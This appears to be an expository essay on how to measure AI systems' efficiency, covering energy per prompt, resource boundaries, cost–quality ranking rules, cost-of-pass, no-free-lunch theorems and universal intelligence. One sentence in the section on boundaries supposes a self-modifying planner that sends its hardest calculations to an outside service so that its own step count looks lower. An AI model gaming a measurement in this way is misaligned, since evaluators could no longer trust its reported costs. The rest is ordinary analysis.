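The choice of which resources to count can change measured efficiency by more than most improvements to the software would. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the energy that Google's Gemini assistant uses to answer a text prompt. The median prompt took 0.24 watt-hours when they counted the specialised AI chips, the computers around them, idle machines held in reserve, and overhead such as cooling. It took 0.10 watt-hours when they used the narrower method of earlier studies, which count mainly the active chips. A company could appear to more than double its efficiency by switching from the first method to the second.

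*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use per task. The figures for one chatbot answer differ by two orders of magnitude, and Bahi attributes most of this to differences in what researchers include and in what they treat as one task. To make the estimates cover the same energy uses, he multiplies those that count only the chips by 1.72 and those that omit only the building's overhead by 1.13. His reference values are 0.34 watt-hours for a short answer, 4.7 for one with extended reasoning and 150 for a task given to a coding agent, so a figure for energy per request is hard to interpret without knowing the type of request.

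For language models, the boundary also affects what counts as outside help. A controller program often writes the model's prompts, checks its answers and has it retry. The work of writing a prompt counts as the system's own only if the boundary includes the controller. Otherwise the prompt is information from outside, and the work of producing it isn't counted. A self-modifying planner could exploit a narrow boundary by sending its hardest calculations to an outside service, which would lower its own step count even if the total amount of computing rose.

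The work rule can also hide resource use, particularly by failed attempts. In one of Sunehag's examples, a program succeeds on a quarter of its attempts, using 4 units when it succeeds and 10 when it fails. It fails three times on average before it succeeds, so the expected total for a success is 34 units. Counting 4 units for every attempt would give only 16. For a system that succeeds by chance, the evaluator also has to state the required reliability. To have at least a 90% chance of success, a model that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts needs 22 attempts, while one that succeeds on two-fifths needs 5.

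### Stored results and the cost of building them

Systems often save work by keeping the results of earlier work. Sunehag calls a stored result work-reducing information if it lowers the minimum work a task requires while everything else stays the same. For example, to measure what an opening book contributes to a chess engine, we would compare the work the engine needs with and without the book to play equally well from the same position, under the same information limit. The book may save no work if the engine also receives a hint containing the same advice.

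The stored item can be a method instead of a list of answers. Sunehag's example is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Finding the first cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates by direct simulation. But after two steps, the neighbour's value has been added twice and cancels out, leaving the first cell plus the third. The values in between also cancel after 4 steps, 8 steps and every later power of two, so after 1,024 steps the answer is the first cell plus the one 1,024 places to its right. A program can find that cell by reading once along the row. This shortcut takes almost no memory to store, although somebody had to discover it.

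The resources used in discovery and construction are part of what it takes to obtain a capability before using it. For example, a chess endgame table lists whether each position with only a few pieces left is won, drawn or lost. The rules of chess determine every entry, so a short program can generate the table, but running that program takes an enormous amount of computing. Looking up a position afterwards takes almost none. If we measure an engine only during play, the table seems to need almost no computing.

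Training a language model also uses a lot of resources before the model is first used. It can even replace work that would otherwise be done during use. Sunehag cites a neural network that learned from the values that a chess engine's search had assigned to moves. The network plays strongly without searching when it chooses a move, because the searching took place before and during its training. The energy figures from Elsworth and colleagues and from Bahi leave out training, so they are suitable for estimating the energy needed for another prompt, but not for deciding whether to train another model.

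Running a model can still cost more than training it. Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues cite a statement by Amazon Web Services that running trained models can account for up to 90% of the cost of machine-learning computing. The cost of training also depends on the starting point. Adapting a trained model to a new task can take far less work than training one from scratch, but only because someone has already done the work of training the first model.

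Some researchers would build this distinction into the definition of intelligence. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, defines acquisition efficiency as the useful information a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. In his toy example, two learners must pick the right one of two actions from observations that include an irrelevant bit. One finds the rule and the other memorises every case. Both gain one useful bit, but the first uses 16 units of energy and the second 24, so their efficiencies are 0.0625 and 0.0417. Djordjevic reports capability separately, as the share of varied environments in which a learner succeeds, and the two score 1.00 and 0.54. Capability needs its own measure because a system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, however capable it is. The example is tiny and uses theoretical minimum energies,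 so it illustrates the definition but doesn't test it.

### When a component pays for itself

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that AI systems will want to become more efficient as early as possible, because an improvement costs something once and then brings benefits for the rest of the system's life. Sunehag's version adds the cost of keeping the improvement. A component is worth having when

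number of tasks × (saving per task − upkeep per task) > cost of building it

Suppose a component takes 1,000 units to build, saves 6 units per task and uses 1 unit per task in upkeep. It saves a net 5 units per task, so it recovers the 1,000 units after 200 tasks and produces a net gain from the next task onwards. If upkeep rose to 6 units per task, it would never recover them. The same rule, with no upkeep, applies to the planner that needed twenty nights to recover a ten-hour search.

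The rule assumes that the component is equally useful on every task. Suppose the planner uses it only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, while upkeep continues on every task. After 1,000 tasks, the component has saved 6 units ten times, or 60 in total, and upkeep alone has used 1,000. A system that estimated the benefit from its first few tasks would greatly overestimate it.

Letting a component go and rebuilding it when necessary may also use fewer resources. If upkeep prevents a 1-in-500 chance of losing the component on each task, and rebuilding it takes 1,000 units, then skipping upkeep uses an average of 2 units per task, so upkeep that takes 1 unit per task is the better choice. If a backup reduces rebuilding to 100 units, the average falls to 0.2 units and the upkeep is no longer worthwhile.

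All these sums assume that the resources are already measured in one unit. Sunehag's full account keeps four totals: the information supplied to the system, the work of acquiring components, the work of doing tasks and maintaining the system, and the storage used over time. If one plan is no worse than another on any total and better on at least one, the evaluator can rank it higher without weighting the totals. Otherwise the evaluator has to choose weights, which again means deciding how much each resource counts relative to the others.

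### Whose work is it?

The weights given to different resources matter a great deal when machines take over work from people. For example, a laboratory might have two ways to produce the next version of its planner. The laboratory can supply up to 20 researcher hours and 1,000 machine hours a day.

| Process | Researcher hours | Machine hours | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 500 | 5 days |
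| New | 40 | 2,000 | 2 days |

The old process needed five days of the researchers' time and half a day of the machines' time, while the new one needs two days of each. The researchers' time limited the old process, so the shortest possible time falls from five days to two. Cutting the human work further would not shorten the project unless the laboratory also got more machines. These times assume that people and machines can work in parallel throughout, which is optimistic if researchers have to wait for results.

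Which process is cheaper depends on prices. If a researcher hour costs $100, the new process is cheaper only when a machine hour costs less than $4. Sunehag proposes measuring each kind of work separately, while capping the other kind at the same level for both processes. With at most 2,000 machine hours available, the minimum human work needed falls from 100 hours to 40. With at most 100 researcher hours available, the minimum machine work needed rises from 500 hours to 2,000. A claim that a successor can improve itself with "less work" could therefore be true of human work but false of machine work.

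Large groups of AI agents can similarly use more computing to save time. Sunehag reports an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's results for a security benchmark, that four agents needed about twice as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as one agent to reach the same score. Sixteen agents needed about twice as many again, though the larger groups may still finish sooner. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to produce a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That is a short time for such a result, but the agents generated about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each.

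Counting only a laboratory's own researchers can also miss human work done elsewhere. AI laboratories now pay other companies to turn professional expertise into automatically scored training tasks, and they train models on code that people outside the laboratory wrote. A laboratory might therefore report a fall in human hours when the hours had only moved to a supplier. Sunehag would include suppliers in the count for the period under study and treat whatever existed at the start as given. The choice of starting date therefore affects the result, because for code written before that date, only the work of obtaining and reading it counts.

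## Combining quality and cost into one ranking

A designer who can score solutions and count resources can draw a performance profile for each system. To rank the systems, the designer also needs an efficiency measure, a rule that combines quality and resource use into one ranking. People commonly use five such rules, which can produce completely different rankings from the same results.

Suppose three solvers work on one task. Their solutions score from 0 to 100, and their costs are in a single unit of computing.

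| Solver | 0.01 units | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Solver A finds a decent solution early and then improves slowly. Solver B starts badly and ends well, and solver C gives a poor answer almost at once and never improves it. Assume that a solver's score changes only at the budgets in the table. The five rules then give these results:

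| Rule | Setting | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Quality divided by cost | Best ratio at any budget | C, with 500 points per unit |
| Best quality within a budget | 1 unit | A, with 50 points |
| | 100 units | B, with 90 points |
| Least cost to reach a threshold | 50 points | A, with 1 unit |
| | 80 points | B, with 100 units |
| Quality minus priced cost | 2 points per unit | A, with 48 points left |
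| | 0.1 points per unit | B, with 80 points left |
| Dominance | All four budgets | Nobody |

### Why the ratio favours cheap, poor work

Solver C gets 5 points for a hundredth of a unit, or 500 points per unit, while the best ratio is 50 for A and 10 for B. But a hundred runs of C still give a solution worth 5 points, so dividing doesn't make sense here. It would make sense if the points added up across runs, as output does for a machine that prints parcel labels, where a hundred runs give a hundred times as many labels.

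Researchers use such ratios for AI systems. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) divides a language model's accuracy by the power it draws, and also by the energy it uses per question. The two ratios can rank models differently because power doesn't account for how long the model takes. A model that draws 50 watts for ten seconds scores higher per watt than an equally accurate one that draws 100 watts for two seconds, although it uses 500 joules instead of 200. In that study, both ratios gave the same rankings. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value of AI systems' work, the ranking depended on which resource was counted. The model GLM 5.2 produced more net value per dollar and per hour than GPT-OSS 120B, but less per megajoule.

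A ratio can also mislead someone who is choosing a budget for a single model. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates the energy that Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, uses on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The model gets more problems right when it may write more tokens of reasoning:

| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Energy (joules) | Accuracy points per kilojoule |
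|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 | 33.7 |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 | 46.8 |
| 6,978 | 27% | 817 | 33.1 |
| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 | 25.8 |

The model reached 46% accuracy with 11,896 tokens. Anyone who set the budget by the ratio would stop the model at 14% accuracy, and would prefer 3% to 27%.

This weakness is well known. In September 2008, Rene de Visser proposed a measure of efficiency on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's:

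efficiency = (output − resource usage) / resource usage

Mahoney (2008) replied that a program that prints the word "paperclip" forever would then count as intelligent, because it produces a lot of text using few resources. Subtracting resource usage from output before dividing doesn't help, because the result equals output divided by resource usage, minus one, which ranks systems the same way as the plain ratio.

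De Visser had added that output and resources should be valued according to scarcity and need, and nobody needs a second "paperclip". That answers Mahoney's example, but somebody still has to assign the values. Mahoney thought that people couldn't tell which outputs are useful above their own level of intelligence, so they would have to rely on outside tests such as the economy, which measures success in dollars, or evolution, which measures it in descendants. Even careful valuation wouldn't stop C from winning, since its solution may really be worth 5 points.

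### Hanson and Yudkowsky on dividing by resources

That same autumn, Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's idea of dividing bits of optimisation by resources and suggested using a production function instead. Economists use this term for a function that gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs. It is like a performance profile with several inputs, such as computing time, memory and staff. Hanson wanted to look at its partial derivatives, which measure how much output rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay the same.

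*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* illustrates the problem by comparing two imaginary minds that have the same goal and work on the same kind of task. One achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and the other achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought the 80-bit mind was probably much better designed.

A comparison with blind guessing supports him. If each guess takes one operation, finding a 40-bit outcome by guessing takes 2⁴⁰ operations on average, or about 1.1 trillion, so the 40-bit mind is hardly better than chance. Finding an 80-bit outcome by guessing would take about 10²⁴ operations, 600 billion times as many as the 80-bit mind used. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed, so dividing bits by operations hides nearly all the difference between the two minds.

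A commenter pointed out that nobody knows what either mind would achieve with the other's resources. With a trillion operations, the 80-bit mind might achieve 79 bits or none. A ratio taken at one budget leaves out this information, which a production function would include.

Yudkowsky doubted that derivatives were much better, since a partial derivative also divides output by resources, using the extra amounts instead of the totals. The three solvers partly support his doubt. Between 1 and 10 units, B gains 50 points and A gains 10, so B's return on each extra unit is five times A's, but at 10 units B only matches A. Derivatives help a manager decide where to use the next hour of computing, but they don't show which solver is better.

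Yudkowsky still wanted the measure to include resources, because otherwise natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers. He argued that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has. This comparison gives engineers and natural selection the same resources, so it doesn't require dividing by them. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked.

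### Dominance

One system dominates another if it does at least as well at every budget compared. Sunehag shows that this is the same as needing no more work to reach any quality level the other system can reach, provided the budgets compared include the smallest one at which the other system reaches each level. Solver A needs less work than solver B to reach 50 points, but only B reaches 80, so neither dominates.

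The result for C depends on which budgets the evaluator includes. At 1, 10 and 100 units, both A and B dominate C. If the evaluator adds a budget of 0.01 units, neither does, because C has 5 points there and A and B have none. An evaluator should therefore choose the budgets before seeing the results and leave out any that no user would have.

Dominance needs no price, deadline or numerical scale of quality, so it works even if a judge can only say which of two solutions is better. It is also the safest of the five rules, because a system that dominates another can't rank below it under the other four if they use the same budgets. But dominance gives no ranking when profiles cross, which happens often. *Large-scale benchmarking of multi-objective soft-computing metaheuristics for redundancy allocation* (2025) compared search methods for deciding how many spare components a system should have.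 Methods modelled on swarms led at small budgets, while several others did well only at very large ones.

A company that owns both A and B can sometimes avoid choosing between them. If it knows its budget in advance, it can use A for budgets below 10 units and B for the rest, and the combination dominates both. If it doesn't, it can run A for one unit and then start B. It will have 50 points almost immediately and 90 after 101 units.

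### Fixing a budget or a threshold

A known deadline settles the choice between A and B, but a company may not know how much time it will have. In *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022) treat the available time as a probability distribution. They consider solvers that differ only in how long they take to find a correct answer. They prove that if someone's preferences between such solvers meet six conditions, that person ranks them by average utility, where utility depends on the running time and the time available. The conditions include preferring faster solvers and preferring X to Z whenever one prefers X to Y and Y to Z.

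The same approach works when quality varies. Suppose the company will have 1 unit with probability *p* and 100 units otherwise. Solver A averages 50*p* + 65(1 − *p*) points and B averages 10*p* + 90(1 − *p*). A is better if *p* is above 5/13, or about 38%.

When the company knows only the average time it will have, Graham and colleagues recommend the distribution that assumes the least beyond that average. If an answer is equally useful at any time before the cutoff, one that takes time *t* is worth e^(−*t*/average) as much as an immediate one. With an average of ten minutes, a ten-minute answer is worth 37% as much as an immediate one, and a thirty-minute answer is worth 5%.

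The choice of utility function has large effects in practice. Graham and colleagues re-scored the parallel solvers from a 2021 satisfiability competition, and each utility function they tried gave a different top three. They also compared 972 settings of the satisfiability solver minisat. The best setting for one utility function achieved as little as 63% of the available utility when scored by another.

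Testers often take a solver's scores at small budgets from the early part of one long run. This can be unfair to a solver that schedules its search to fit its budget. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) found that one family of evolutionary search methods did better in 40 of 51 comparisons when it could adjust its schedule to a known budget. B might have scored only 10 points after one unit because it was following a schedule for 100 units. A fair test would rerun B with a stated budget of one unit.

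*COCO* (2016), the guide to a platform for testing optimisation programs, favours setting a quality threshold and measuring the time taken to reach it, because times are easier to interpret than quality scores. But a threshold doesn't show how far a program misses by. *FrontierOR* (2026), which tests programs written by language models, passes a program only if its solution is within 1% of the one found by Gurobi, a commercial solver. Programs that are 1.1% and 50% away both fail, so the benchmark also reports continuous measures of quality and time. According to *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025), AlgoPerf, a benchmark for methods of training neural networks, similarly gives a method no credit on a task if it misses the target. A method's score also depends on which other methods take part, because AlgoPerf compares each training time with the fastest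 on that task.

Deciding how to score a failed run is also hard. A common solution is to stop every run at a time cap and average the times, counting a failed run as the cap. Graham and colleagues show that this implies solving the problem has no value in itself. With a cap of 100 seconds, a solver that solves every problem in 99 seconds averages 99, and one that solves nothing averages 100. The 2021 competition counted a failed run as twice the cap, which raises the second solver's average to 200. This is an improvement, but the factor of two is arbitrary.

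### Putting a price on the resource

With a price, the evaluator calculates quality minus price times cost and lets each solver stop at its best point. At 2 points per unit, A stops after 1 unit with 48 points left, and B can do no better than 40, by stopping after 10 units. At 0.1 points per unit, B uses all 100 units and has 80 points left, while A's best is 59. The full range of prices gives this:

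| Price in points per unit | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | B for 100 units |
| 0.33 to 1.11 | A or B for 10 units |
| 1.11 to 45.5 | A for 1 unit |
| 45.5 to 500 | C for 0.01 units |

Hanson's derivatives set the boundaries here. Between 10 and 100 units, B gains 30 points, or 0.33 per unit, so continuing is worthwhile only if a unit costs less than 0.33 points. Solver C can still win, but only when computing is too expensive to justify buying even one whole unit. *Cost-aware Stopping and Benchmarking for Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to searches that improve solutions over many generations, combining the quality a search has reached with the cost of each generation.

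*Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025), a paper on low-power models for medical implants, gives a simple case where a ratio is not enough. One version of a model has an accuracy of 0.7, and the next reaches 0.8 but uses twice the energy. If the old version uses one unit of energy, accuracy divided by energy falls from 0.7 to 0.4. That ratio doesn't show whether the extra 0.1 of accuracy is worth the extra unit of energy. The designers need to decide that based on the patient and the battery.

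Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, measure both quality and cost in dollars. For each question, they add the model's fee, a price for the user's waiting time, and, if the answer is wrong, a price for the mistake. They compared six models on hard mathematics problems. If waiting cost nothing, the models that reason at length before answering were the better choice once a mistake cost more than 1 cent. If waiting cost $10 a minute, those models were the better choice only once a mistake cost more than $10. Break-even prices like these are more useful than a single winner because readers can compare them with their own costs.

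Finding the right price for an error is difficult. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They assume an average payout of about $500,000 and a lawsuit after roughly one error in 1,500, which gives $333 per error. That figure covers only payouts and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that used it would undervalue accuracy.

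Prices also can't always replace budgets. Zellinger and Thomson prove that, under certain conditions, going through all possible prices finds every undominated choice. When those conditions don't hold, it can miss some. Suppose A and B both scored 52 instead of 60 at 10 units. That would still be the best score possible with 10 units, but it would not be the best choice at any price. At prices above 0.22 points per unit, stopping after 1 unit would be better, and at prices below 0.42, continuing to 100 would be better. A company with exactly 10 units would still want the 52 points.

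### Two formulas and the choices inside them

Some researchers have put quality and cost into one general formula. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls his measure efficient pragmatic general intelligence. In Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, the score of an agent is:

score = Σ *ν*(*μ*) · *γ*(*g*, *μ*) · *τ*(*g*, *μ*, *T*) · [*η*(*Q*) / *Q*] · *V*

The sum runs over environments *μ*, goals *g*, periods of time *T* and amounts of resources *Q*. *V* is the agent's expected reward for that goal in that environment and period, and *η*(*Q*) is the probability that it uses *Q* units of resources. The weights *ν* and *γ* set the importance of each environment and goal. *τ* is 1 if the period is suitable for judging the goal and 0 otherwise.

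Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into the single number *Q* "for simplicity". Anyone using the formula therefore first has to decide how much memory equals an hour of computing, which the formula does not specify. Dividing by *Q* also again favors solver C, as the ratio did.

The formula can also reward an agent for giving up quickly, because it multiplies the average reward by the average of 1/*Q*. Suppose an agent always uses 100 units on a task and always earns a reward of 1. Its score on that task is 0.01. If it instead gives up half the time, after using 0.01 units and earning nothing, its average reward falls to 0.5, but the average of 1/*Q* rises from 0.01 to about 50. Its score is now about 25, which is 2,500 times as high. Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids these problems by keeping time, memory and energy separate and looking for undominated agents.

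The compression–prediction–resource measure from Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, is less extreme:

*I* = *C*^α · *P*^β / [1 + ln(1 + *T*/*T*₀)]^γ

*C* is higher for systems whose description, including the model itself, is shorter, and *P* is higher for systems that predict better. *T* is the amount of a resource the system uses, and *T*₀ is a reference amount of the same resource. The evaluator chooses the three exponents, which are all positive. As *T* approaches zero, the denominator approaches 1, so a trivial solver can't get an enormous score just by using almost none of the resource.

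To see what the choices do, use the scores of the three solvers in place of *P* and give all three the same *C* of 1:

| *T*₀ | γ | A's best | B's best | C's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29.5 | 17.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 59.4 | 82.2 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 54.7 | 75.7 | 5.0 |

Changing either *T*₀ or γ is enough to move B ahead of A. Jiang acknowledges that a new *T*₀ defines a new protocol and can change the ranking. He also proves that a dominated system always scores lower than the one that dominates it, whatever the exponents. The exponents therefore affect the order of two systems only when neither dominates the other, which is when people need a formula.

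The logarithm is also a choice, based on Jiang's assumption that multiplying 1 + *T*/*T*₀ by the same factor always adds the same burden. With *T*₀ at 1, raising *T* from 1 unit to 1,000 makes the denominator less than five times as large, but a company that buys its computing by the unit pays a thousand times as much. Jiang advises evaluators to remove any system that breaks a hard limit, such as a maximum delay, before scoring, because otherwise a short description could make up for a missed deadline. When the exponents are uncertain, he suggests choosing the system whose worst score over the plausible range is highest.

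Developers can also estimate an exponent from data, but this doesn't make the measure neutral. *InfiX-V1* (2026) compares models by "intelligence per compute", assuming that the computing needed to train a model grows as (1 − *S*)^(−1/α), where *S* is its average benchmark score. Halving the error rate therefore justifies four times as much computing if α is 0.5, and sixteen times as much if α is 0.25. The developers estimated α from other open models, and their own model came first by a factor of about eight. That lead may reflect real progress, but its size depends on which models they used for the estimate.

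### Solvers that succeed by chance

For solvers that use randomness, such as language models, the cost of a solution depends on how reliable it has to be. If each attempt succeeds with probability *θ*, independently of the others, the number of attempts needed for a reliability of *r* is:

attempts = ln(1 − *r*) / ln(1 − *θ*), rounded up

For 90% reliability, this formula gives 22 attempts at a success rate of 1/10 and 5 at a success rate of 2/5, as mentioned earlier.

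An evaluator could instead use the average cost of a success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates this by dividing the cost of an attempt by its success rate, which gives the cost of 10 attempts for the 1/10 solver and 2.5 attempts for the 2/5 solver. The method is based on Farrell's 1957 theory of productive efficiency, so it partly answers Yudkowsky, who had asked economists how production theory could improve on dividing by resources. But he wanted a measure that didn't rely on a known goal or outside prices, and this one needs both.

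The two approaches can disagree. Suppose an attempt by the 1/10 solver costs 1 unit and an attempt by the 2/5 solver costs 4.2:

| Success rate | Cost per attempt | Average cost | Cost for 50% reliability | Cost for 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 22 |
| 2/5 | 4.2 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 21 |

The 1/10 solver is cheaper on average, and the 2/5 solver is cheaper at 90% reliability. A company with thousands of similar problems should use the average, since expensive runs and cheap ones will balance out. If it has one important problem and must reserve the computing in advance, it should use the cost at the reliability it needs. That cost is also less affected by rare failures. A solver that hangs forever once in a thousand runs has an infinite average cost, although its cost at 90% reliability may be small.

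Cost-of-pass is cost divided by quality, the inverse of the ratio, so it gives the same ranking for a single problem. It doesn't share the ratio's weakness as long as someone can recognise a correct answer for free, because a cheap model can then keep trying until it produces one. Suppose one model costs 0.1 cents per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, while another costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time. A correct answer costs 10 cents on average from the cheap model and $1.11 from the expensive one. But if a person has to check each answer at a cost of 5 cents, those averages rise to $5.10 and $1.17.

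Retrying also works only if the model has some chance of solving the problem. A model that always solves two-fifths of the problems and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 2/5, but more attempts won't change that. Erol and colleagues therefore estimate the success rate for each problem separately. If a model never solves a problem, its cost on that problem is infinite, so the company would pay a human expert instead.

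### What speaks for each rule

Dominance should come first, because its results hold for every deadline, standard and price within the budgets compared. A designer can use it to discard some systems without justifying a weight or an exponent.

For the systems that remain, the best rule depends on the user's situation. A fixed budget suits someone with a deadline or a machine of limited size, such as a dispatcher whose driver is waiting. A threshold suits tasks where exceeding the standard brings no benefit, such as finding a valid proof. If the solver is random, the designer should also state the required reliability. A price is best when the user can buy more of the resource or has other uses for it, because it compares each improvement with those other uses.

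The ratio suits output that accumulates, such as correct answers to thousands of separate problems. It also does no harm when systems are equal in quality, because it then ranks them from lowest to highest cost. It is the weakest of the five methods when the output is a single solution whose quality can vary.

The designer should fix the budget, threshold or price before seeing the results, because someone who chose the price afterwards could make any of the three solvers rank first.

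## Comparing systems across many kinds of problem

A ranking on one problem is weak evidence of how good the systems are. If the parcel company tests planners on a single round of 200 addresses, the best possible entry is a program that stores the best route and prints it. This program needs almost no computing, but it is useless the next day, when the addresses are different.

A larger set of rounds prevents this, but then the result depends on the mix of rounds. Suppose planner P saves an average of 100 kilometres on country rounds and 20 on city rounds, while planner Q saves 70 and 40. If half the rounds are in the country, P averages 60 kilometres and Q 55. If only a fifth are, P averages 36 and Q 46. P saves more on average when country rounds make up more than 40% of the total.

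The company therefore needs a task distribution, meaning the set of problems it uses to compare systems and the weight given to each. It can take the weights from last year's orders. The designer of a general-purpose system has no such record, and might try to be neutral by giving every possible problem the same weight.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Equal weights make a ranking impossible, as Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved. Their theorem concerns methods that look for good values of an unknown function by testing one candidate, learning its value and then choosing another. It rests on four assumptions:

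- There are finitely many candidates and finitely many possible values.
- Every way of assigning values to candidates has the same weight.
- A method never tests the same candidate twice.
- A method's performance depends only on the values it has found, so computing between tests costs nothing.

Under these assumptions, all methods have the same average performance after any given number of tests.

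To see why, suppose there are three routes, A, B and C, each either good (1) or bad (0), which gives eight possible functions. A fixed method tests A and then B. An adaptive method tests B first, then A if B was good or C if B was bad.

| Values of A, B, C | Fixed method finds | Adaptive method finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
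| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Across the eight cases, each method gets every possible pair of results exactly twice, so it finds at least one good route in six of them. Whatever the results so far, the next route is good in half of the cases that match those results. Past results therefore carry no information about untested routes, and a method gains no advantage by adapting to them.

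On average, a search method designed to fail does as well as any other. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two searches for low values, one that always moves downhill and one that always moves uphill. Across all functions, the downhill search's wins and losses cancel out when each is weighted by its margin.

The theorem doesn't count the computation a method does between tests, so an efficiency measure could still distinguish between methods. The method that computes least between tests would score highest, because that computation brings no benefit when all functions have equal weight.

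On real delivery problems, some search methods can do better on average than others. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider sets of functions that all have the same weight. All methods perform equally well on average over such a set only if it is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling a function's values among the candidates always produces another function in the set. For example, suppose exactly one of three routes, A, B and C, is good. The three possible functions form a closed set, and any method needs two tests on average to find the good route. If C is never the good route, the remaining two functions do not form a closed set. Testing A and then B takes 1.5 tests on average, while testing C, then A, then B takes 2.5.

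On a real map, swapping two neighbouring stops usually changes the length of a route only a little. The swapping planner relies on this pattern, which shuffling the lengths would destroy. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

Wolpert agrees that the uniform distribution is a mathematical tool and not a description of the world. But he points out that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed isn't enough to choose a method. A method's performance depends on how well it fits the distribution of problems, so its designer has to argue for a particular distribution.

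The same holds for choosing a program by testing it. Wolpert imagines two scientists choosing from the same list of learning algorithms. One picks the algorithm that made the fewest errors on held-out data, and the other picks the one that made the most. Averaged over all functions, their choices predict new cases equally well. Nobody would copy the second scientist, which shows how firmly people believe that past test results carry over to new problems. Wolpert notes that nobody has stated this assumption mathematically. A self-modifying system that picks its successor by test scores also depends on it.

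### Weighting environments by simplicity

One general answer is to give simple problems more weight. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do this for agents, which act in an environment and receive observations and rewards. They define an agent's universal intelligence as:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over all environments *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is agent *π*'s expected total reward in environment *μ*. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

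This weighting favours agents that can exploit simple patterns of many kinds. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess. They rank an agent that can look two steps ahead higher still. In one of their environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom.

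The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply here because the weights are unequal. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) found that some search methods beat others under simplicity weighting, but the average number of tests still grows in proportion to the number of candidates for every method.

A function can be simple to describe but hard to search. Suppose one candidate in a million scores 1 and the rest score 0. Specifying the position of the 1 takes about 20 bits, plus a few more to describe the pattern, whereas a typical list of a million zeros and ones needs about a million bits. But if the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere, every method needs about 500,000 tests on average to find it. Everitt and colleagues add that the limit they prove is very loose. For a search program 100 bits long, it guarantees only that the average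 number of tests is at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the number of candidates, so methods may still differ greatly in practice.

#### The reference machine

Changing the reference machine changes the length of every description by at most a fixed number of bits, but even that can reverse a ranking. Suppose that on a new machine the single bit 0 describes chess, and every other environment needs its old description with a 1 in front. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 1/2. If Deep Blue earns the full reward at chess, it scores at least 0.5, while an agent that earns nothing at chess scores at most 0.5, even if it excels at everything else.

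Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of machine can change how agents rank. They suggest allowing only very simple machines, which would exclude the chess machine, and expect the remaining choice to matter little for highly capable agents. But they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one machine.

#### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can calculate *K* for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of these run for a very long time with no sign of whether they will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a test. An evaluator could estimate the score by sampling environments, but the estimate would depend on the sample.

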